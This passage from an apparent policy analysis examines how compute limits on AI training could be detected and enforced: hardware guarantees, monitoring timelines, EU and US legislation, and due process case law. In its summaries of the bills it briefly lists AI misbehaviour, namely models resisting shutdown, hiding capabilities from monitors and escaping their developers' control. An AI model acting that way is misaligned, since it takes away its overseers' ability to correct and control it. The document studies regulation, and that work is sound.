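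People who work at a hidden site can report things that outside measurements cannot detect. Five of the eight proposals include protections for whistleblowers. Scher recommends anonymous reporting channels and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which could matter if the developer's own government is behind the run. Whistleblowing also becomes less reliable as the limit falls, because a run over a lower limit can take place at a smaller facility with fewer employees.

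A satellite image or an informant's report usually gives the regulator reason to suspect a run over the limit. Inspectors then have to confirm the suspicion on site, preferably before the operator can prepare. In another country, they would also need a legal right to enter.

### Hardware that refuses to continue

Under all the methods described so far, the developer can still break the limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the limit into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which controls everything that enters or leaves the chip. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

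To measure training compute, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to each result it passes on. The receipt records how many operations went into the result, including those performed earlier on other chips. The devices can trace these receipts back to the untrained model and add up the operations, counting each only once.

Suppose 1,000 devices are training one model under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and each has contributed 9.9 × 10^20. Their receipts add up to 9.9 × 10^23, so the devices could together perform another 10^22 operations and would then stop. The networking lock described earlier only limits how many chips can work together, while this system would enforce the compute limit directly.

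Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that only reports the total and leaves any response to the authorities. It could certify that a model took less than 10^24 FLOP without disclosing the exact figure. Blocking the run has an advantage over reporting it when the threat of punishment is weak. A terrorist group may not care about a fine, and a powerful state may be able to ignore one, but neither could continue the run on a device that had stopped working. But a blocking device that miscounted could stop a lawful run before anyone had considered the developer's explanation, so someone would need the authority to correct it quickly.

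Hardware enforcement would still need much of the conventional system. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to require occasional physical inspections, and therefore a registry of owners and locations. Inspectors would also have to monitor production. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 devices, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one of them. Hardware enforcement would not cover old or secretly made chips that lack a guarantee processor, and a country able to make its own chips could leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones.

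The technology was still some way from deployment when these proposals were written. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that reaching a very high standard of physical security and developing the verification software could take several years. Scher and Thiergart had earlier thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Nvidia's chips already had some of the necessary encryption and identity checks, though in early 2025 these did not yet work across several chips at once. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends a guarantee processor powerful enough to double-check part of the main chip's work, which for Nvidia's Blackwell chips means about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still listed hardware mechanisms among the proposals with unfinished details.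 A government that adopted a compute limit soon would therefore have to begin with inspectors, registries and meters.

### During the run or after it

The methods differ greatly in how quickly they could alert a regulator that wants to issue a stop order.

| Method | What it can reveal | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | missing chips | at the next check, possibly before any run |
| Satellite images | a large undeclared facility | once its cooling equipment is visible |
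| Probe on each chip | undeclared training | within seconds in Kimpson's test |
| Power meter for the site | a large synchronised run | after minutes, or up to a day or more if concealed |
| Re-running samples | the compute a run used | normally after it ends, within 30 days in Shavit's example |
| Whistleblowers | plans, hidden sites or false declarations | at any time |
| Guarantee processor | the running total | during the run, with the option of blocking it |

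The registry and the satellite images can lead inspectors to a site in time, and a meter can then show whether a run is under way there, but not how much compute it has already used. The regulator can, however, calculate the earliest time the run could pass the limit. An undeclared run on 10,000 H100s could reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP about 28 hours after it began, assuming that all the chips work at their full rated speed. An alarm after five minutes leaves more than a day to question the operator and prepare a stop order. If concealment delays the alarm by a day, about four hours remain. The same site would need more than three years to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

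Shavit suggests that regulators could catch a run before it finishes by designing their random inspections to detect runs that have used only a fraction of the limit. This works best for long runs under high limits. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP and inspectors wanted to detect runs at one tenth of that, they would have to examine about 76,000 chips a year from an owner of 100,000. Even then, a run that used 10,000 of the chips would finish within days, probably before the next monthly inspection.

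## What current laws and bills allow, and where they require a warning

Regulators in the European Union and the United States cannot currently stop a training run or punish its developer just because the run is very large. They would have to rely on powers that legislators created for other purposes, such as checking a company's safety documents or restricting exports. Several bills before the US Congress would add to these powers, and one would reportedly create an actual compute limit.

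Whether a developer gets a warning depends mostly on what the law punishes. If the law punishes only disobeying a stop order, the developer may train as much as it likes until the order arrives, and can then avoid every penalty by stopping. The order therefore works as a warning even if the regulator issued it without notice. If crossing 10^25 FLOP is itself the offence, the developer is liable as soon as it passes that figure, without prior notice, unless legislators have chosen to include a cure period.

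### Fines under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that passes 10^25 FLOP takes on duties, and the offence lies in neglecting them. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine their providers. A case can go through four stages:

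1. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents or information. The request must give its purpose and a deadline, and must mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
2. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
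4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act guarantees the provider a warning only at the last stage: before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any of the first three stages, but the Act does not require one. Once the provider has received the preliminary findings, it has no right to escape the fine by correcting the breach. If it has made binding commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission must take them into account when it sets the amount.

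The 3 per cent ceiling applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover.

The Commission can fine a provider for negligent as well as intentional breaches. A developer could therefore be fined for an honest mistake, such as forgetting to count the compute it used for reinforcement learning and so failing to notify the Commission of a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP. It could explain the mistake before being fined, but the explanation might not prevent the fine.

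These powers are poorly suited to stopping a training run. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model affects its availability on the market. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. By the time the AI Office has a model to evaluate, most of the training will usually be over. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

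### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

*The FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would let the US government issue emergency orders suspending a model's development as well as its use, whereas the Commission cannot suspend development. BillTrack50's *US HR9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce act against an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

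The Secretary would have no grounds for an order against even a 10^27 FLOP run unless something suggested that the resulting model would be dangerous. But "imminent" means only that the risk is present or impending. On a literal reading, the Secretary would not have to show that any harm was close, so a determined official might find the test fairly easy to meet.

The bill is also unclear about training runs in progress. It applies to developers that have started training a frontier model, but it defines such a model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that had used 5 × 10^25 operations so far could argue that its model was not yet covered. The Secretary would reply that starting to train a frontier model was enough. A law designed to stop runs early would need clearer wording.

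The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The bill requires notice and a chance to cure but doesn't specify how long the notice period must be, and the Secretary could postpone both if the risk were too imminent. If the Secretary gave a week's notice, the largest data centre of December 2025 could perform another 10^26 FLOP during that week.

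If the Secretary skips the notice and serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to apply for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and reach a decision within 30 days of the application. A developer that applies at once will have a decision by 31 March, while one that applies on the last day may have to wait until 10 April. Either wait is far longer than the two days the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule normally allows before a hearing begins. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

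The provisional order lapses after 45 days, in this case on 15 April, or seven days after the decision on the hearing if that is earlier. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and must issue a final order with written findings before the first one lapses to keep the run suspended. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims, though they might strike down that limit.

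A mistaken order could be damaging even if it lasted only 45 days. In that time, the largest data centre of December 2025 could have performed about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training. To limit the damage, the bill requires each order to state the conditions for lifting it and, where a correction could remove the risk, to describe that correction. If asked to lift an order, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

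A developer also could not avoid the order by continuing under another name. Unless the Secretary provided otherwise, the order would cover versions the developer made by fine-tuning or merging the model, and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. It would also bind affiliated companies and anyone else who knowingly helped the developer continue.

A company that obeyed would pay no penalty under this part of the bill, however much compute it had already used. If it disobeyed, it could face the fine of up to $10 million a day, and the Attorney General could obtain a court order against it without proving irreparable harm. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed someone else to do so, could also go to prison for up to ten years.

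### Duties that apply without an order

*The FRONTIER Act* provides no cure period for violations of its ordinary reporting duties. A developer that fails to publish a required safety report, for example, could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect the money, so the developer would have a hearing, but publishing the report late would not remove its liability.

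One of these duties comes close to a compute limit. A large developer may not develop a model above 10^26 operations unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. A developer is large if it and its affiliates have had revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. If such a company trained without filing, it would be in breach from the first day the duty applied, with no order or warning, though it could make the same run lawful by filing a form.

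The penalty is $10,000 a day. Over a full year that comes to $3.65 million, about a third of the maximum for disobeying an emergency order for a single day. Still, the provision shows how a legislature can punish a secret run without forbidding large runs in general. The offence is failing to declare the developer, and inspectors could prove it without showing that the model was dangerous.

S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is a Senate bill with a similar structure and a heavier penalty. According to Legisletter's summary, it would require federal review of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that did not comply would owe at least $1 million a day, whereas the fines in *The FRONTIER Act* are maximums, which a court could reduce to a token sum for a small mistake.

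Developers would get at least 180 days' published notice of any change to the thresholds in *The FRONTIER Act*, and the change would apply only to duties that arose afterwards. However, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would be a serious defect in a compute limit.

The bill could also create a legal obstacle for other attempts to stop a run. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law authorised the restriction and expressly referred to this part of the bill. A compute limit might avoid the problem because it depends on the size of the run and does not require a finding of imminent risk. It would still be safer for a law setting such a limit to include the reference, since a developer would certainly argue that the bill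 blocks the limit.

### Shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in July 2026, deals mainly with models already in use. It would require certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering users, cut off access and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order a company to take such steps.

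The Secretary would first have to determine that an incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

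Structured tests do not count. The bar for harm is lower than in *The FRONTIER Act*, and two of the incidents, interference and concealment, require no harm. But the incident must already have happened, so an official who expected a model to become dangerous could not use this power to prevent it.

The bill also does not give the Secretary a clear power over training. The actions it names all concern a model's operation and use. Because it says an order "may include" these actions, it might also allow other measures, but they would have to be proportionate to the incident. An over-limit run is not an incident under any of the four definitions. If a model caused an incident during its own training, the Secretary could perhaps argue that shutting it down meant halting the run, but that would be a narrow and uncertain basis for enforcing a compute limit.

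The bill's coverage would leave further gaps. It applies only to systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. At $2 per H100-hour, close to what Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply, $100 million buys about 50 million chip-hours, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. If the price halved, the threshold would automatically rise to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The bill also covers only companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would not cover a developer that trained in secret and had nothing on sale.

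CISA would have to update these definitions every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the agency would also decide which security incidents the rules cover, so their final scope could differ from the bill as introduced.

An order would not require prior notice. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Unlike *The FRONTIER Act*, the bill sets no expiry date for an order.

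The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations, but only after reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Secretary would have to consider whether the company had acted in good faith and had reported the violation voluntarily.

The bill also has a cure period, under which a trivial violation, or one caused by a technical defect, would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovery. The regulator does not have to send a letter first, so a company that found its own mistake could correct it and avoid the fine. This works for a defect such as a shutdown mechanism that fails a test, because an engineer can repair it. If a future compute limit copied the clause, legislators would have to specify how small a breach must be to count as trivial. Exceeding a limit of 10^27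 FLOP by four per cent might be trivial, but the excess would equal forty complete runs of 10^24 FLOP.

The AI Environmental Impacts Act (H.R. 9183) would have officials seek corrective action first. This is reasonable for many environmental problems, which a company can reduce by changing how it operates, but it is harder to apply to a finished training run.

### A reported limit of 10^25 FLOP

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the clearest example of a limit-based bill. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called the bill "forthcoming" when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026. They presented it later that month.

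*Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover every system trained with 10^25 operations or more, and lists the bill as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Heffernan is a market commentator who strongly opposes the bill. The sponsors' own summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no compute figure, so Heffernan's threshold warrants some caution.

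If the figure is right, the bill would temporarily ban training runs above the threshold at which the EU requires reporting. Many models already exceed that threshold, so the pause would affect ordinary work at leading companies, not only record-breaking runs.

Sanders and Casar propose much heavier penalties than those in the other bills: the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which presumably means forced dissolution, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. They compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary mentions no notice to the developer and no cure period. A trial would still decide whether the developer had broken the law, but a promise to stop at that point would not undo the offence.

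The penalties would also apply to people who attempt to violate or circumvent the pause, so a developer might be liable before reaching 10^25 FLOP. For example, if a developer has used 2 × 10^24 FLOP and its internal plan shows that the run will continue to 3 × 10^25, prosecutors could argue that it has already attempted a violation. This would give the authorities grounds to intervene early without warning, if they could obtain the plan.

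Honest mistakes may receive more protection than the sponsors' summary suggests. According to Heffernan, the prison terms are for company policymakers and unaffiliated people who break the rules recklessly. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive who relied on a careful but wrong calculation would probably not be reckless, but one who knew that nobody had counted the later training stages might be.

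A warning could matter under such a standard even though the law did not require one. If officials had written to the company about a suspicious run and the company had continued it, its executives could hardly claim they were unaware of the risk. A prosecutor might therefore want a warning on file, while an official concerned mainly with stopping the run would want to act immediately.

The bill's definition of superintelligence would also be difficult for the new agency to apply. It includes systems that can "easily be modified" to match or exceed human capabilities across a broad range of tasks. Developers may reasonably disagree about whether a model meets that description, especially before anyone has tested it. A penalty without warning is easier to defend for the compute limit than for the capability ban, because developers can calculate in advance whether a run will exceed 10^25 FLOP.

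Sanders also has a bill that would limit computing capacity without counting FLOP. As Heffernan describes it, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442) would freeze the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a list of protections. It would cover sites above 20 megawatts with dense server racks or liquid cooling, as well as sites that develop or run AI models at scale. Enforcement would be simpler because officials can see construction more easily than computation, but existing sites could continue to train models.

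In September, the Associated Press reported that the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times). But Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said that a pause and a ban should top the agenda on the first day, Heffernan reports. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then, including those described here, will lapse, and their sponsors must introduce them again.

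Even then, a compute limit would be hard to enact. President Trump has resisted stricter oversight of AI, and the projected Democratic majorities are short of the two thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. The sponsors would also have to persuade members of their own party who prefer a reporting law.

### The H20 notice

US export controls offer a precedent for imposing a technical restriction on one company at short notice. The Commerce Department can tell an exporter that a product now needs a licence, and the company must then stop shipping the product until it has one. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers to stay within the limits the United States set in 2023.

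On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export H20 chips to China. On 14 April it added that the requirement would remain in force indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages in a Securities and Exchange Commission filing dated 15 April, and said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It recorded a $4.5 billion charge for the quarter and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of chips. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

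The notice gave Nvidia warning before it could break the new rule. Its earlier sales remained lawful, and it would have broken the rule only by exporting H20s without a licence afterwards. But it had no grace period in which to sell the chips it had already made. A developer could similarly lose the money it had spent on a training run if a regulator lowered the compute limit partway through and ordered it to stop.

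That loss can far exceed the penalties. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge equals 450 days of the maximum daily fine for disobeying an order under *The FRONTIER Act*. A cure period would not have helped, because Nvidia had nothing to correct. It needed time to sell its inventory, but allowing those sales would have defeated the purpose of the restriction.

### When the order is the warning

Under the H20 notice and the emergency orders in the two July bills, the government tells a company what it must stop doing and punishes it only if it continues. This gives the company a clear way to avoid punishment, but it also means the government has to know about the activity, identify the company and deliver the order before the activity ends.

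A developer could exploit such a law by finishing its training run before the order arrived, and a large site could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP within a day. If officials discovered the run a week later, they could perhaps restrict the model, but they could not fine the developer for disobeying an order they had never sent.

Making it an offence to exceed the limit removes that advantage, because the developer would still be liable if an audit uncovered the run months later. However, the measurement then has to be much more reliable. A developer that receives a stop order knows what it has to do, whatever the true FLOP count. If the count alone determines guilt, an error in the running total can turn a lawful run into an offence. The law therefore needs an agreed counting method, and preferably a way for developers to ask about doubtful cases before they start.

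A legislature could both make crossing the limit an offence and give the regulator a separate power to halt a run, with an additional daily fine for continuing. A developer caught during the run would then have a reason to stop at once, because every further day would add to its penalty. Without the daily fine, a developer that had already incurred the full penalty might decide to finish the model.

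Current laws and bills would treat the same training run very differently. Suppose an American developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, tells no government, and intends to sell it in Europe. Under the EU AI Act, the developer's offence would be failing to notify the Commission, which would have to hear the developer's case before imposing a fine. The run would be too small to fall under *The FRONTIER Act*, and its computing power, at a cost of about $20 million, would also be too little for the *AI Kill Switch Act*. Under the reported terms of the superintelligence bill, the developer would have broken the law halfway through the run and might face dissolution without a warning.

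| Instrument | What triggers action | Who acts | Notice or chance to correct first | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | neglect of a provider's duties | European Commission | preliminary findings and a hearing before a fine; no right to cure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | in force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| *The FRONTIER Act*, emergency orders | imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | yes, unless the risk is too imminent; then a chance to cure promptly afterwards | $10 million a day for disobeying; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | in committee in September 2026 |
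| *The FRONTIER Act*, reporting duties | failure to report | Attorney General, or participating state attorneys general | no cure period | $1 million a day | same bill |
| *AI Kill Switch Act* | an incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | none before an order; notice and a hearing before a fine; 30 days to correct minor violations | $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions | introduced in July 2026 |
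| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | reportedly, training with 10^25 operations or more during the pause | new federal agency | none in the sponsors' summary | dissolution of the company; up to 20 years in prison | presented in September 2026 |
| H20 export notice | the government's decision that the chip needs a licence | US Commerce Department | the notice itself, with no grace period for existing stock | penalties under export law for unlicensed shipments | issued in April 2025; licences promised in July 2025 |

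## What due process requires before a regulator acts

*The FRONTIER Act* would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model's development before hearing from the developer. The developer would probably challenge the order under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the federal government to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Fourteenth Amendment puts the same duty on the states. Courts do not require a warning in every case. No court appears to have ruled on a compute limit, but decisions about disability benefits, spoiled poultry, coal mines and television give a fair idea of how a court would approach one.

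### Weighing the interests

The usual test comes from Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case about disability benefits. A state agency had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled, and the government ended his payments without first giving him a hearing. The Court weighed three things:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
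- the risk that the existing procedure leads to a mistake, and how far a further safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost, although a final decision on such a claim could take more than a year. The agency had told him its reasons and let him reply in writing, and he would have received full back pay if he had won later. The agency's decision depended mostly on medical reports, and Powell thought a hearing would add little to them.

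A developer's interest in continuing a training run is mainly financial. At about $2 per H100-hour, 10,000 idle H100s cost $480,000 a day. The developer can usually resume from a checkpoint, but it may lose its lead over a competitor, which no later ruling can restore. Back pay would have covered most of Eldridge's loss. A compute law could bring developers closer to his position by compensating them for mistaken orders and keeping the orders short.

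The risk of a mistake depends on the evidence. A FLOP count based on chip records is relatively strong evidence because an expert can check it on paper. An alarm from a power meter is much weaker, and an innocent operator might be able to explain it within an hour. A regulator with no other evidence should therefore ask the operator for an explanation before halting anything.

A regulator does not need to hold anything like a trial to hear the developer first. According to Powell, the Court had required a hearing close to a trial before a cut-off only once, for welfare recipients who might otherwise have had nothing to live on. A regulator with a day to spare could send the developer its figures and allow several hours for a written reply.

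The government's interest in acting before a hearing depends mostly on how soon the training run would reach the limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its rated speed performs 10^24 FLOP in about six hours, so waiting a week for a hearing would make a limit of 10^24 useless at that site. If the limit were 10^27 and the run still had 10^26 FLOP to go, the same cluster would need about 24 days to reach it. A court would probably ask why the regulator had not heard the developer during that time.

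### Acting first and holding the hearing afterwards

Courts have long allowed officials to act before a hearing when public safety is at stake. The U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908) concerned city health officials who wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. The storage company said the poultry was sound and would keep for another three months, leaving plenty of time for a hearing. The Court sided with the city. It asked who would guard the food in the meantime, and held that the legislature had wide discretion to decide whether a hearing had to come first.

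The company could sue for damages afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the food had been unfit to eat. Their earlier finding would not count as proof. The company objected that destroying the poultry would also destroy the evidence. That objection would be stronger for a trained model, because its checkpoints may help show how much compute the run used. A regulator can avoid the problem by ordering the developer to halt the run and preserve the checkpoints, and by waiting until after the hearing to decide whether to delete the model.

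The Chicago officials had also shut down the company's whole business until it handed over the poultry. The U.S. Supreme Court did not have to rule on the shutdown, but called it "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". Similarly, an order against one training run should not stop the rest of the data centre from serving its customers.

The closest precedent for a stop order is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld immediate cessation orders against coal mines. Congress had introduced the orders after a mine-waste dam collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, in 1972, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. Under the law, the Secretary of the Interior must halt a mining operation at once if a violation creates an immediate danger to the public or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. For less serious violations, the operator gets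 a notice and a reasonable time to correct the problem, and the Secretary halts the operation only if the operator fails to do so.

A lower court had struck down the immediate orders, partly because officials had overturned, on appeal, three that inspectors issued against one company. The U.S. Supreme Court took the reversals as a sign that the appeals worked, though it said that a pattern of abuse might change the result. The Court relied on the law's clear criteria and on the prompt hearings that followed an order. An operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. The order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine.

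The mining law's definition of imminent danger would adapt well to a compute limit. Under that definition, a danger to the public is imminent if it can reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can correct the problem. A compute law could allow an immediate stop order if a run is likely to pass the limit before a hearing can be held. Suppose that a hearing takes five days and the limit is 10^25 FLOP. In five days, 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed perform about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator could therefore stop the run before a hearing only once it had used about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

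The comparison is weaker on harm. Rotten food makes people ill and a collapsing dam drowns them, but exceeding a compute limit may not harm anyone. Congress would need to explain why it considers runs of that size dangerous, and a court might be less willing to accept its judgment about a model that nobody has built. This would be hardest under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because people already use GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which both took more compute than that to train. A limit of 10^27 FLOP avoids that objection, since no known run has reached it, but runs on that scale usually leave time for a hearing. The regulator therefore most needs to act quickly under the lower limits, where the danger is hardest to demonstrate.

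The form of the order matters too. In *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980), another challenge to the mining law, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee noted that a cessation order stops an activity without giving the government physical control of the property. An order to pause a training run would do the same. The regulator would have more to justify if it seized the chips or remotely disabled them so that they could do no work at all.

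### The SEC's timetable

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a procedure for acting quickly without leaving the recipient of an order to wait for months. Under its rules in the eCFR, it may issue a temporary order only if a violation is likely to cause serious harm before the main proceedings end, such as significant losses to investors or missing assets. The order must describe the suspected violation, the expected harm and exactly what the recipient must do or stop doing. It states the date and hour of issue and takes effect when the recipient is served.

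If the SEC skips the prior hearing, it must base that decision on specific facts and explain it in the order. A recipient that wants a hearing has ten days to ask for one. Suppose that a similar rule covered training runs, and that a developer received an order on 1 March and applied the same day:

1. The hearing begins by 3 March, unless the developer agrees to wait or the regulator shows good cause for a later date.
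2. The regulator decides by 6 March. It can extend this once for good cause, to 11 March.
3. If it has still not decided by 11 March, the order is suspended until it does.

For a cluster of 10,000 H100s, ten days of waiting would cost about $4.8 million, compared with $14.4 million for the 30 days that *The FRONTIER Act* allows for a decision.

The automatic suspension in the eCFR puts pressure on the SEC to decide, but under a compute limit a late decision would let a possibly unlawful run continue. The cluster in the example could add another 10^24 FLOP in less than two and a half days. Congress could instead require the regulator to get a court's permission to extend the halt beyond the tenth day. The burden would still be on the regulator, and the run would not restart merely because an official had missed a deadline.

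The hearing could focus mainly on whether the run had passed the limit or was about to. The developer would bring its transcript and chip records, and the regulator its measurements. Two days is very little time to repeat parts of a large run, so the first decision would probably have to be based on a few samples. A fuller investigation could follow while the developer kept the model intact.

### Clear rules and personal warnings

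A penalty raises a different issue. The developer usually gets a hearing before it has to pay, but it may not have had fair notice, meaning a rule clear enough that it could have known its conduct was forbidden. Justice Kennedy explained this principle in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), a dispute about swearing and nudity on television.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had indicated for years that it was unlikely to punish a single swear word or a brief glimpse of nudity. In 2004 it adopted a stricter policy, then applied it to programmes that Fox and ABC had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. It fined ABC and its affiliated stations nearly $1.24 million for seven seconds of nudity. The Supreme Court set aside the FCC's decisions against both companies. The FCC had not fined Fox, but its decisions could still have increased a later penalty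 and damaged the company's reputation.

The FCC could have satisfied due process by publishing a clear policy before ABC aired the programme. It did not have to warn ABC individually. Likewise, the Constitution does not require a regulator to warn each developer individually before punishing a first breach of a published compute limit.

Kennedy also explained that a rule is too vague if nobody can tell what fact the government has to prove, but not merely because that fact is hard to prove. A limit of 10^24 operations can therefore be clear enough even though regulators struggle to count operations at a hidden site. The superintelligence bill's capability ban is much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge.

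The compute limit needs precise counting rules. A developer might use 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^23 to have an older model write part of the training data. If the older model's work counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^24, which is over a limit of 10^24. If the law does not say whether it counts, the developer has a good defence against a fine.

The regulator might still win the argument about what the law means. Christopher Wright, a former general counsel of the FCC, describes this happening in *Trinity Broadcasting* (2000). The FCC had refused to renew a broadcaster's licence because minority members did not really control its board. A federal appeals court accepted the FCC's reading of the rule as reasonable, but would not let it punish the broadcaster, because the rule had not made the requirement clear. A regulator could similarly be allowed to count generated training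 data in future runs, but not to fine the developer for the first one.

Developers are also entitled to know roughly how severe a penalty may be. Wright gives the example of TerraCom, a phone company whose customer records a reporter obtained from a contractor's server. The FCC proposed a fine of $10 million for TerraCom and an associated company, and claimed it could have demanded about $9 billion by treating each of 305,065 records as a separate violation. The law limited the fine for a single continuing violation to $1 million before adjustment for inflation. The wireless industry's trade association paid for Wright's paper, so he had reason to pick cases that made the FCC look bad, but his example shows a real problem in drafting a compute law, since the maximum fine can depend on how the regulator counts violations.

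Suppose a law sets a fine of $1 million "for each violation" and a developer uses 1,000 chips for a forbidden run lasting 30 days. The fine is $1 million if the whole run is one violation, $30 million if each day is a separate violation, and $1 billion if each chip is. The law should specify whether violations are counted by run, day or chip.

### Changes to the limit and older models

If the regulator lowers the limit during a training run, the reasoning in the Fox case protects the developer from a fine for computation it has already used, but not from a stop order or a penalty for continuing. The same protection should apply if the regulator keeps the same limit but changes how it counts computation, since this can also make a lawful run unlawful.

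The developer might ask for compensation for the unfinished model. The mine operators in *Hodel* argued that the new law had effectively taken their land. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this because the law still let them mine under certain conditions and use the land in other ways, but individual owners could still try to show that the law had taken their property. A compute limit leaves chips available for smaller runs and for inference, so a general challenge would probably fail too. A developer that had to destroy a half-trained model because the regulator lowered the limit would have a better case, especially if the regulator had approved the run.

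Companies that trained models before any limit existed have stronger protection. The Constitution forbids Congress and the states from making past conduct a crime. Congress has more freedom to impose civil penalties retroactively, but under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) courts assume that a new law does not penalise past conduct unless Congress clearly says it does. The government can still regulate how a company uses an old model in the future.

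Further training is a less obvious case. If a developer fine-tunes DeepSeek-R1 with 4 × 10^22 FLOP after a limit of 10^24 takes effect, the new training is far below the limit, but the model's total is about four times the limit. A law could reasonably apply the limit to either figure, as long as developers can find out which one before they begin.

### Surprise inspections and warrants

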